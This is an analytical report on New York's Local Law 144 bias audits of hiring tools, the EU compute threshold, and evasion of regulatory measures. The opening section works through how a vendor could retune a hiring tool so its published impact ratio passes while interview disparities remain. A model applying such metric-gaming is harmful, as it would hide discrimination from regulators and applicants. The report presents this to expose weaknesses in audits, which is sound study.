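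New York's scoring rate can reward compliance with the letter because it depends only on who scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 56 men and 44 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 44/56, or 0.79. The employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, who are 15 men and 5 women.

The vendor adjusts the tool so that six men just above the median change places with six women just below it. Fifty of each sex now score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. Nobody near the top has moved, so the same 15 men and 5 women get interviews, and the ratio of the interview rates stays at 0.33. Even one swap would have raised the published figure above four-fifths, to 45/55, or 0.82.

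The vendor removed the original gap at the median, which was about 1.7 standard deviations, small enough that most courts would attribute it to chance. The gap in interviews remains, and at about 2.4 standard deviations it is probably not due to chance.

To do this, the vendor has to know the formula and control the ranking near the middle. Developers worry that adding points to women's scores would itself count as discrimination, because it uses an applicant's sex directly. But the vendor could train many versions of the tool without sex as an input and keep one that happens to rank the two sexes evenly around the median. An auditor could expose the change by calculating the ratio at the 90th percentile, as Credo AI had asked the city to require.

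Computer scientists recognised this weakness long before New York's law. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives the example of an organisation that selects equal shares of two groups but deliberately picks unqualified people from one of them, to justify rejecting that group in future. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a review of fairness measures, describes tests that compare only selection rates as particularly easy to manipulate.

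Volkswagen's diesel cars show how far a large company will go to pass a test. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 vehicles with such software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

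Regulators found the software after an independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Within a week of its first formal notice in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would screen for such devices. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

The comparison with hiring tools has limits. US law explicitly bans "defeat devices", so Volkswagen broke the letter of the law as well as its purpose, and it had to pass the test to sell the cars. New York's audit rule has no equivalent ban on tuning a tool to the median. The Volkswagen case is better evidence that a predictable test encourages manipulation when a lot of money depends on passing, and that measuring the product in normal use can expose the manipulation.

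### Clustering below a threshold

French labour law provides evidence about many more companies. When a firm reached 50 employees, it had to set up a works council to represent staff, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied firms' tax returns from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly with size, but in France there was a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. US firms showed no such bulge.

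Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold. About 12% of those with exactly 49 employees had 49 again the following year, compared with 4% at 47. Garicano and colleagues concluded that many firms were limiting their growth, and estimated that the duties cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They doubted that false reporting explained much of the pattern, because lying to the authorities risked heavy fines and even prison.

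Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* by comparing the tax returns with payroll records. Employers must file payroll data for each worker and can be fined heavily for mistakes. When Askenazy and colleagues used those data to recalculate firms' size under the definition used in the tax returns, the bulge disappeared.

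The share of firms that understated their size jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. These omissions brought the declared figure to exactly 49, a pattern that ordinary counting errors would not produce.

Askenazy and colleagues suggest that firms could do this safely because the headcount on a tax return doesn't affect the tax, so inspectors had little reason to check it. The legal duties depended on a different count, of full-time equivalents over many months, which was hard to calculate and not public. Unions looking for firms without a works council often had only the declared number. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% once their declared size passed 49, so in practice the duties depended on the declared size.

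Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll records, and thought a jump at 50 workers was still visible, though less clear. They also found unusually high productivity among firms just below 50, which would make sense if successful firms were refusing to grow. But a firm with 55 workers that declares 49 would also look unusually productive, because researchers would be dividing its output among too few people. The payroll evidence makes it likely that much of the bulge came from firms underreporting their workers, though some firms may really have stayed small.

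Researchers can look for the same sign of evasion under other laws by checking whether unusually many cases fall just below a legal threshold and unusually few just above it. They need enough cases to know what the distribution would look like without the law, or a comparison with somewhere the law doesn't apply. If the cluster below the threshold appears in both the companies' declared figures and an independent record, the companies have probably changed what they do, but if it appears only in the declared figures, they have probably changed the accounting.

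A missing bulge is weaker evidence, because errors in the figures can hide one. In Garicano and colleagues' model, the bulge was visible when firm sizes had typical errors of around 15%, but almost impossible to see at around 50%. The Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates could also blur a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP. Such a cluster would be harder to detect anyway, because there are far fewer AI models of that size than French firms with about 50 employees.

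### What a company gains

The main counterargument is that companies manipulate a measure only when they gain by it. Volkswagen needed to pass its test, and a French firm could avoid expensive duties by declaring 49 employees. An employer in New York with a ratio of 0.33 has to publish it but can keep using the tool, so it has less reason to pay a vendor to rearrange applicants around the median.

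The published audits give this reply some support. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits they examined. If vendors routinely adjusted their tools to look good, there should be fewer low ratios. But all of the low ratios involved race, or race combined with sex, where there are more groups to balance and some are very small. The absence of low ratios for sex alone could mean that gaps between men and women are small in these tools, or that vendors have already tuned them for sex.

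The four-fifths rule may also work as an unofficial pass mark. Courts don't treat it as decisive, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States. A vendor whose customers believe that has a commercial reason to keep its ratios above 0.8, whatever New York's law requires. An unusual number of published ratios just above 0.8 would be a sign that the rule works this way.

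Employers have more reason to avoid the law altogether than to improve their ratios. Avoiding it saves the cost of the audit and keeps an embarrassing figure from the public and from rejected applicants' lawyers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so those with the worst ratios may never publish them. Adding a pass mark would give employers even more reason to avoid the law, and a new reason to tune their tools to meet it.

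## Whether New York's published ratios reveal biased tools

New York City keeps no public collection of the audits that employers publish, so anyone who wants to compare them has to search one website at a time. Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours on this over about 18 months, starting when the law took effect in July 2023. They read careers pages, job adverts and privacy policies, and when they found one audit on an auditor's website, they looked for others by the same firm. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the previous year's results, so the team saved permanent copies.

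The team found 44 reports from 31 employers and software vendors, published up to early November 2024. Many reports cover several tools or kinds of job, and counting each separately gave 116 audits. The team copied the figures into one dataset and checked every entry against the original report. If a report's numbers contradicted one another, they recorded them as printed, because any correction would have been a guess.

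### How often ratios fell below 0.8

How widespread bias appears depends on how the results are counted. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. When each audit's results for sex, for race and for the two combined are counted as separate sets, Gerchick and colleagues found a low ratio in 23% of the sets. In 41% of the low results, a group of non-white applicants advanced at less than four-fifths of the rate of a white group. The rest showed few clear trends in which group did badly or which did best.

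*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reported figures that look much better. With the help of 155 students, the researchers collected 13 distinct reports in the law's first months. Only nine of the 386 ratios in these reports (2.3%) were below 0.8, although the paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%.

One study counts audits and the other counts ratios, which helps reconcile their results. An audit that covers every required group contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 3% chance of being below 0.8, the probability of at least one low ratio would be 1 − 0.97^23, or about 50%. This is only a rough guide, because ratios in the same audit aren't independent. One low ratio among 23 may mean that the tool disadvantages the group it describes, or just that the group is small.

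The high ratios are also hard to interpret, because employers with bad results may not have published them. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups. They couldn't establish why, and the auditors gave impressions rather than counts, but the published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

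### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. The rule requires the report to include the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest ratio each group could have if these applicants were counted.

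Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and there are x applicants of unknown race. If all x belong to the group, its selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

depending on whether the tool rejected all of them or selected all of them. Dividing by the highest group's rate turns these into limits on the impact ratio.

For example, if a tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants known to belong to a racial group, the group's selection rate is 45%. If the highest rate for any group is 50%, the published ratio is 0.9. Another 100 applicants are of unknown race. If they all belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate is 90/300, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate is 190/300, or 63%, and the ratio is 1.27. The calculation holds the top group's rate at 50%, although unknown applicants who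 belonged to that group would change it too.

On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it would then get 20 of the 100 unknown ones, and its ratio would be between 0.82 and 1.0.

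Even the 28% is a worst case, because the lower limit still assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant assigned to the group. Both percentages show how many ratios could be below 0.8, not how many are, and both presumably include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

Auditors could narrow these limits without learning anybody's race, because they can look up which of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 45 of the 100 in the example. In the worst case, only the 55 rejected applicants belong to the group, which now gives a selection rate of 90/255 and a ratio of 0.71. In the best case, only the 45 selected applicants belong to it, which gives a selection rate of 135/245 and a ratio of 1.10. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for people of unknown race or sex, which the rule doesn't require.

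Large amounts of data were still missing in 2026. Idiro Analytics' *Phenom Fit Score Gen 1 AEDT Audit Report* (2026), posted by the insurer Swiss Re, covers 12.5 million applications scored by software from the vendor Phenom. Nearly a million of the applicants had declined to give their ethnicity or had chosen "Other". Another vendor, Eightfold, sells a tool that rates how well candidates match a job. The race ratios in its *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) cover 15.4 million candidates and leave out 85.6 million. Eightfold also sells software that conducts interviews, and the sex ratios in its *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) leave out 1,235 of 2,880 applicants.

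The table applies the method of Gerchick and colleagues to one group from each audit.

| Audit and group | Share of applicants unknown | Published ratio | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenom, white applicants | 8% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Eightfold interviewer, women | 43% | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| Eightfold matching, Asian candidates | 85% | 0.94 | 0.05 | 1.46 |

Race is missing for 85.6 million candidates, or 85% of the records, so the published ratios describe only people who state their race. The tool may treat them differently from people who don't. Having 15.4 million records that do include race doesn't solve this, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the error from studying an unrepresentative group.

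Missing data may matter less for some other uses of an audit. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare several ways of building a prediction model and recommend the fairest. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation 37% of the time. Rerunning the audit with all the labels but a different random seed and sample changed it 54% of the time. However, Tomar hid the labels only from the models and still used them to measure the results, whereas New York's auditors lack them when they measure. The more useful lesson for those auditors is to publish how much a figure would vary if they repeated the audit.

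The EU has tried to make this kind of data easier to use. Its data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. A 2026 amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

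The processing must be strictly necessary, and allowed only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must also secure the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and give no other party access to them. That last condition could cause difficulties for an outside auditor of the kind New York requires. The article does not require the newly covered companies to look for bias. It also can't make applicants answer questions about their ethnicity, and unanswered questions are the main obstacle in New York.

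### Errors in applying the rule

Some of the problems arose because auditors did not follow the city's definition, and the city could correct those problems without changing the definition. The clearest sign is that 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible when the highest rate is the denominator.

Nearly all of these audits were by one firm, DCI Consulting Group, and concerned interview and assessment tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI combined results from several uses of a tool. HireVue (2023), a report posted by the drug company Pfizer, warns that its combined ratios "cannot be computed directly from the aggregated selection rates" printed beside them. This could happen if the combined ratio is an average of separate ratios. If women's selection rate is 0.9 times men's in one job and 1.3 times men's in another, the average is 1.1, which may differ from the ratio of the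 aggregated rates. The method may be defensible, but readers cannot check the result, which removes one of the main advantages of a common formula.

Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports that different employers had posted, again in DCI's audits. They call these "silent duplicates" because the reports don't mention the overlap. The 54% therefore reflects one auditor's method more than a widespread misunderstanding, and the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 independent tests.

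HackerRank (2024) posted an audit of software that flags possible plagiarism in coding tests, and it contains simpler errors. The page lists a ratio of 0.866 for black applicants, but the rates beside it, 0.762 and 0.860, produce a ratio of 0.886. It reports identical results for 807 black men and 807 black women, although the table for race has only 1,070 black applicants. One table also seems to have the labels for white and Asian applicants swapped. The audit firm, BABL AI, gave the software a "pass" in every section.

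HackerRank had guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, which the city had told auditors not to do. BABL AI acknowledged that the city would probably treat the results as test data and said readers should interpret them with this limitation in mind.

Some reports leave out information that the rule requires. Idiro Analytics excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants because each group made up less than 2% of the total, but did not publish their numbers or scoring rates. Readers therefore can't work out the missing ratios. Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease had no ratios for race, according to Wright and colleagues. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.

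Both of Eightfold's pages calculate the share of each group that scored "at or above" the median, but the rule counts only people who scored above it. In the interviewer's audit, 73% of the 2,880 applicants scored at or above the median. At most half can have scored above it, so at least 23% must have had exactly the median score, and the rule would not count them.

The matching tool gives scores in half-star steps, so it may also have many ties at the median. Counting them could change the ratios a lot, as in the earlier example of star ratings. Readers could work out by how much only if Eightfold published the number of ties.

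### Problems that remain when auditors follow the rule

Much of what Gerchick and colleagues found came from audits that complied with the rule, and they attribute only a small part of it to violations.

Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% used data whose source couldn't be identified. Test data varied widely between audits. Some used randomly generated scores, and in one audit the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

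The race results in Eightfold's interviewer audit also came from test data, because there were too few real applicants of known race. A language model played 12 candidate personas in practice interviews, using names that suggested different races. All the ratios were at least 0.96. This is a reasonable test of whether the software reacts to a name. But real applicants may also differ in dialect, schooling or work history, and disparate impact usually arises from differences like those. Using the same 12 personas under every kind of name would remove most of those differences from the test.

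Historical data can be just as uninformative about a particular employer. Jump Trading, a financial firm, posted BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) on its website. The audit covers Eightfold's matching tool across Eightfold's customers, so a job applicant who reads it learns how the tool scored people in general, but not how Jump Trading's own applicants fared. Suited's *Model Audit Results* pools candidates from every law firm that uses its assessment, over more than four years. If the tool changed during that time, the pooled ratios might not show it.

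Auditors also disagree about which median to use. Eightfold compared everyone with a single median for the whole population. Idiro Analytics calculated a separate median for each of 260,985 job postings and counted the applicants who scored above the median for their job. Idiro's method compares people with their actual competitors. If women mostly applied for jobs in which everyone gets high scores, a single median would make the tool look favourable to women even if it ranked them below the men who applied for the same jobs. The rule refers to the median of the sample, so a single median fits its wording better, although it is less informative.

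The audit firm Eticas found more of these gaps when it wrote software to automate the city's calculation. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) complain that an audit can use data from any place and almost any period. The racial breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the applicants were not New Yorkers. They want auditors to use only data from the last 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

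They also want the city to end the exclusion for groups below 2%. According to the census figures they cite, Pacific Islander women make up 0.02% of New York's population and Native American women 0.11%, so an employer whose applicants mirror the city's population could leave out both groups every year. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

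The two proposals conflict. An employer with 10,000 typical New York applicants a year would have about two Pacific Islander women, too few for a useful ratio. Pooling data from several years or employers would produce larger groups, but the first proposal would restrict pooling. A minimum number of people would be a better cutoff than a minimum percentage. NYU Langone's *2026 NUY Langone Bias Audit Results* (2026) gives "xx" instead of a ratio for Pacific Islander applicants because they are only 0.24% of the total. But there are 1,231 of them, enough to estimate their selection rate to within about three percentage points, and their 70% rate was the highest of any group.

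Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also point out that auditors rely on data from the company they are auditing, a problem that no change to the formula would solve. Eightfold and HackerRank ran their own tests, and BABL AI then reviewed the evidence. Eticas proposes that regulators fully re-audit a small, random share of audited tools. The firm sells audits and would benefit from more of them, but random checks are common in other industries and might also catch the simpler errors in published tables.

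### Unofficial passes

Local Law 144 has no pass mark, but auditors and vendors often write as if it did. Idiro Analytics concluded that Phenom's ratios were above 0.80 and therefore "in line with NYC Local Law 144 requirements", and that the tool treated groups equitably. Eightfold writes on its page, "We passed." A "pass" from BABL AI means that the company's testing and internal controls met BABL AI's own criteria, and BABL AI states in its reports that they do not certify a tool as free of bias. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed anyone.

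The accounting firm PwC's *independent bias audit* (2026) shows that a ratio can be above 0.8 even when failure rates differ widely. 70.3% of Asian applicants passed the screen, compared with 86.2% of both white applicants and applicants of two or more races, which gives a ratio of 0.81 for Asian applicants. But 29.7% of Asian applicants failed, compared with 13.8% of white applicants, so Asian applicants were more than twice as likely to fail. With 41,715 Asian and 24,464 white applicants, the gap is about 46 standard deviations, which rules out chance.

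PwC doesn't state how many applicants were of unknown race, although the rule requires it. Its totals imply that there were at least 3,668. If about 800 of them were Asian applicants who failed, the ratio would drop below 0.8.

Readers can see this disparity only because the law made PwC publish the counts. They still can't tell whether the tool is biased, because the audit has no information about the applicants' qualifications. The data also came from earlier applications, because PwC had not yet started using the tool. PwC's notice doesn't make clear whether the results came from running the new tool on those applications or from the process the tool was about to replace.

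## Which employers New York's definition reached

Most employers in New York seem to have published no audit. Whether they are breaking the law depends largely on whether their hiring tools "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as the law's definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) requires. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, knew of no product that fully replaced people in hiring, so in practice the law's reach depends on when a tool "substantially assists" them.

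### A test of weights

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) limited that phrase to tools whose output is the only basis for a decision, carries the most weight or is used to overrule other conclusions. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) concluded that employers could apparently use a tool in any other way without an audit.

Suppose an employer bases its decisions 40% on a software score, 35% on an interview and 25% on references. The employer needs an audit because the score has the largest weight. If it changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, it no longer needs one, although the score still counts for 40%.

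DCWP did not define "weighted", and the weight an employer assigns to a score can differ from the score's real influence. An employer might add a software score to an interview mark, both out of 100, and hire the people with the highest totals. The two have equal weight, so the law seems not to apply. But interviewers often give nearly everyone similar marks. If the standard deviation is 20 points for the software scores and 4 for the interview marks, and the two are uncorrelated, the software accounts for 96% of the variance in the totals (400/416). Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that it isn't clear how anybody would find out if a hiring manager relied most on the software in practice.

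An employer can fall under the law even if a person makes the final choice. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer needs an audit even though it uses a tool only to screen résumés and schedule interviews. It is less clear how much screening a tool can do before it becomes the deciding factor. In Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, the lawyer K.C. Halm says that if software leaves only 30 résumés for people to read, the employer has arguably relied solely on the software to reject everyone else. Employers reply that they don't blindly trust the scores and sometimes look further down the list when the software ranks too few people highly.

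The rule also limits the law to programs in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. If a manager decides that a degree is worth ten points and each year of experience two, the law doesn't cover a program that adds up the points. Groves and colleagues note that this exempts even weights someone set by hand to discriminate.

Groves and colleagues also analysed 46 public comments on DCWP's second draft. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, while companies wanted to keep it. DCWP could not have deleted words from the Council's statute, but it could have interpreted them more broadly, for example to include any score that affects who advances. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied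 to weaken the definition.

### How employers used the wording

Some employers changed their plans because of the definition. Paul White, who audits hiring practices at the consultancy Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside after the final rule came out in April 2023 because, they said, people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. DCWP's *Proposed Rule Amendments* of December 2022 already began its definition with "to rely solely on a simplified output", so the clients may have been waiting for the final text.

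Other companies discussed turning off their tools for jobs in New York. Turning them off complies with the law and spares New Yorkers any bias in the software, but it leaves them with human recruiters whose decisions nobody has to audit. It could also be inconvenient for a company that recruits nationally.

According to the lawyer James Sherer, some companies may also have reasoned that they had to "publish" their results only to candidates. This third argument was much weaker, because DCWP's rule requires employers with covered tools to make the results publicly available on the employment section of their website. Showing them only to applicants would violate the rule.

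### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance*, the study by Wright and colleagues that supplied some of the published ratios discussed earlier, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. They searched in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

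| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 18 employers had only 13 different reports, because some posted the same report as their software vendor. The number of employers with notices was also 13, by coincidence. Only 11 employers had both a report and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

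The 5% figure may be too high for similar employers. The researchers drew the 391 names at random from a list of 511 that included employers added from a pilot study. The pilot had already found audits at 14 employers, and a random draw would include about 11 of them. Without those 11, the count would be 7 out of 380, or about 2%. Some of the 11 might have been on the list anyway, so the true figure is probably between 2% and 5%. The list was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers in retail or warehousing may behave differently.

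Even a rate of 2% would not prove that the other 98% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit but can't tell whether the employer needed one. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit, and the right-hand column of the table shows how DCWP's rule applies to each.

| Why a student might find nothing | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
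| The employer uses no AEDT | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Yes, if it is right |
| It has never heard of the law | Not if its tool is in scope |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Not if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Not if its tool is in scope |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Yes, but the audit results must still be online |
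| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Not if the audit results are hard to find |

The students may well have missed notices and audits that employers had posted. Those who found nothing had clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audits. Some employers had put the documents in a website footer or an FAQ.

The researchers worked with Consumer Reports to email the employers and ask whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used AEDTs elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. These replies suggest that the law's scope matters a great deal, but they come from only 26 of the 391 employers, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to answer. Some of the 23 may also use no hiring software at all.

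Nobody has a reliable count of how many employers use AEDTs. Fleischer-Black cites studies suggesting that about 75% of large companies do. If the same share of the 267 employers with jobs in New York City used them, that would be about 200 employers, but only 14 posted audits. However, surveys of who uses such software don't measure how much weight recruiters give it, which determines whether the law applies.

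### What auditors told researchers

Auditors deal with employers that have at least considered complying. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most auditors approved of the law's aims but thought it worked poorly, and several complained that its scope was too open to interpretation. One said the first hurdle was often a client asking whether an audit was a good use of resources.

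Auditors also had trouble obtaining data. The law puts duties on employers, but software vendors often hold the records that an auditor needs. Vendors worried about releasing sensitive data or details of their products, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes blocked access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Some employers gave full access to their data only after early results indicated a problem.

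The rule left auditors a lot of freedom in choosing which records to study. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though auditors denied doing this themselves. Picking rows this way would be an example of choosing the data, one of the four routes described earlier. The interviews don't establish how often, if ever, this happened.

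Interviewees described some practices that were plainly against the rules. Auditors said that people still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the city's instructions. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Some employers had another department of the same company do their audits and considered it independent, although DCWP's rule excludes anyone with an employment relationship with the employer.

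The clients mentioned earlier that paid for an audit but did not post it are a more direct sign of violation. *Null Compliance* reports that their auditors considered their tools in scope, which would mean that, unlike White's clients, they could not rely on the definition.

Their lawyers may have thought this was safer. At $1,500 a day, the fines for one continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, and the employer pays them only if the city notices the violation. A published low ratio could support a discrimination case, which might cost much more.

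### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

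Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. One company can account for several potential violations, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The count may even be low, given how often Gerchick and colleagues found the date of first use missing.

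These 32 companies were on the list because Cornell researchers or the American Civil Liberties Union had already found their audits. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DCWP missed errors, but it provides no evidence about companies that had posted no audit.

For those companies, DCWP relied mostly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's phone line for information and complaints, and 75% of their calls about AEDTs never reached DCWP. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Even a working phone line would have helped little, because applicants can rarely tell that software has scored them unless the employer notifies them. An employer that publishes nothing is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that publishes a flawed audit.

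Sources disagree about whether the law let DCWP investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it did not. The Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare, and DCWP blamed limited resources, which suggests that a lack of legal power was not the main problem.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the agency mostly waited for complaints and did not receive many of the ones people tried to make. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix its handling of complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating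 all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs.

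It is unclear whether DCWP has penalised anyone under Local Law 144 in 2026. In late August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) illustrated the regulation of AI in employment with three developments, and the one from New York City was the Comptroller's audit. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees.

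### Three explanations for the low count

Employers may have avoided the law legally, broken it, or ignored it because the city rarely checked. Weak enforcement is the best documented of these explanations, and it is compatible with the other two. If DCWP rarely checks, nobody is likely to challenge an employer that reads the definition in its own favor or knowingly withholds an audit.

The evidence suggests that some employers avoided the law legally and others violated it. White's clients set audits aside because of the definition, and 23 of the 26 employers that answered the survey said the law did not apply to them. Auditors also knew of employers that used tools the law covered and hid the results. This evidence can't show how common either practice was, because the auditors gave no totals and too few employers answered the survey.

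Some innocent explanations have become less convincing with time. In late 2023, an employer might not have known about the law or might still have been looking for an auditor. Yet by November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found reports from only 31 employers and vendors. They searched a different sample from the students, so the two counts can't show a trend, but there was no sign that many more employers had started publishing reports.

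The scope definition probably accounts for much of the low count, because it gives employers a lawful reason to publish nothing, and several said they relied on it. But public data don't show which employers were right to decide that their tools were exempt. The clearest sign of a violation would be a notice announcing an AEDT without an accompanying audit. Based on the students' totals, at most two employers fit that description, and they may have posted audits that the students didn't find.

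DCWP could find out more by choosing employers at random from those that have posted nothing and checking how they use their software. If it examined 60 and none needed an audit, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such employers did (0.95^60 is about 0.046). If ten or more of the 60 needed one, that would be strong evidence against DCWP's claim that non-compliance is not widespread.

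## Whether the compute threshold still finds the most capable models

Employers in New York can often decide for themselves that a score carries too little weight for the law to apply. Companies have less discretion under the EU's compute threshold, because it depends on whether a model took more than 10^25 operations to train. Lawmakers chose that figure to identify the most capable models, but by late 2026 it covered many models far behind the leaders and missed some very capable ones.

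### The models above the line

Most developers don't publish their training compute, so counts of models above 10^25 FLOP depend on how much they rely on estimates. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model with an officially reported figure above that level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 by about mid-2025 using its own estimates.

To find candidates, its researchers reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs. They also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold, and checked the most popular large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted each model only once, ignoring fine-tuned versions such as the many based on Llama 3.1 405B.

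| Epoch AI's confidence | Models | Usual basis for the estimate | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | Model size and amount of data, or hardware and training time | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3 |
| Low | 14 | Benchmark scores, training cost or partial hardware details | GPT-4o, Mistral Large |
| Speculative | 10 | The developer's resources and comparison with other models | o3, Veo 3 |

Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were below the compute threshold but could not rule out. If all 22 were above it, the count would be 55.

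The estimates from benchmark scores are rough. Epoch AI used models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, then used the curves to estimate compute from scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Two of the seven results it lists fall on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. These two models were the closest to the threshold, where accuracy matters most to a regulator.

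OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. The rest include one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, several from China, and two from the French company Mistral, the only EU developer on the list. A provider has duties under the Act only if it supplies its model in the EU, so those duties may never have applied to some of the 33.

### How far the leaders have moved

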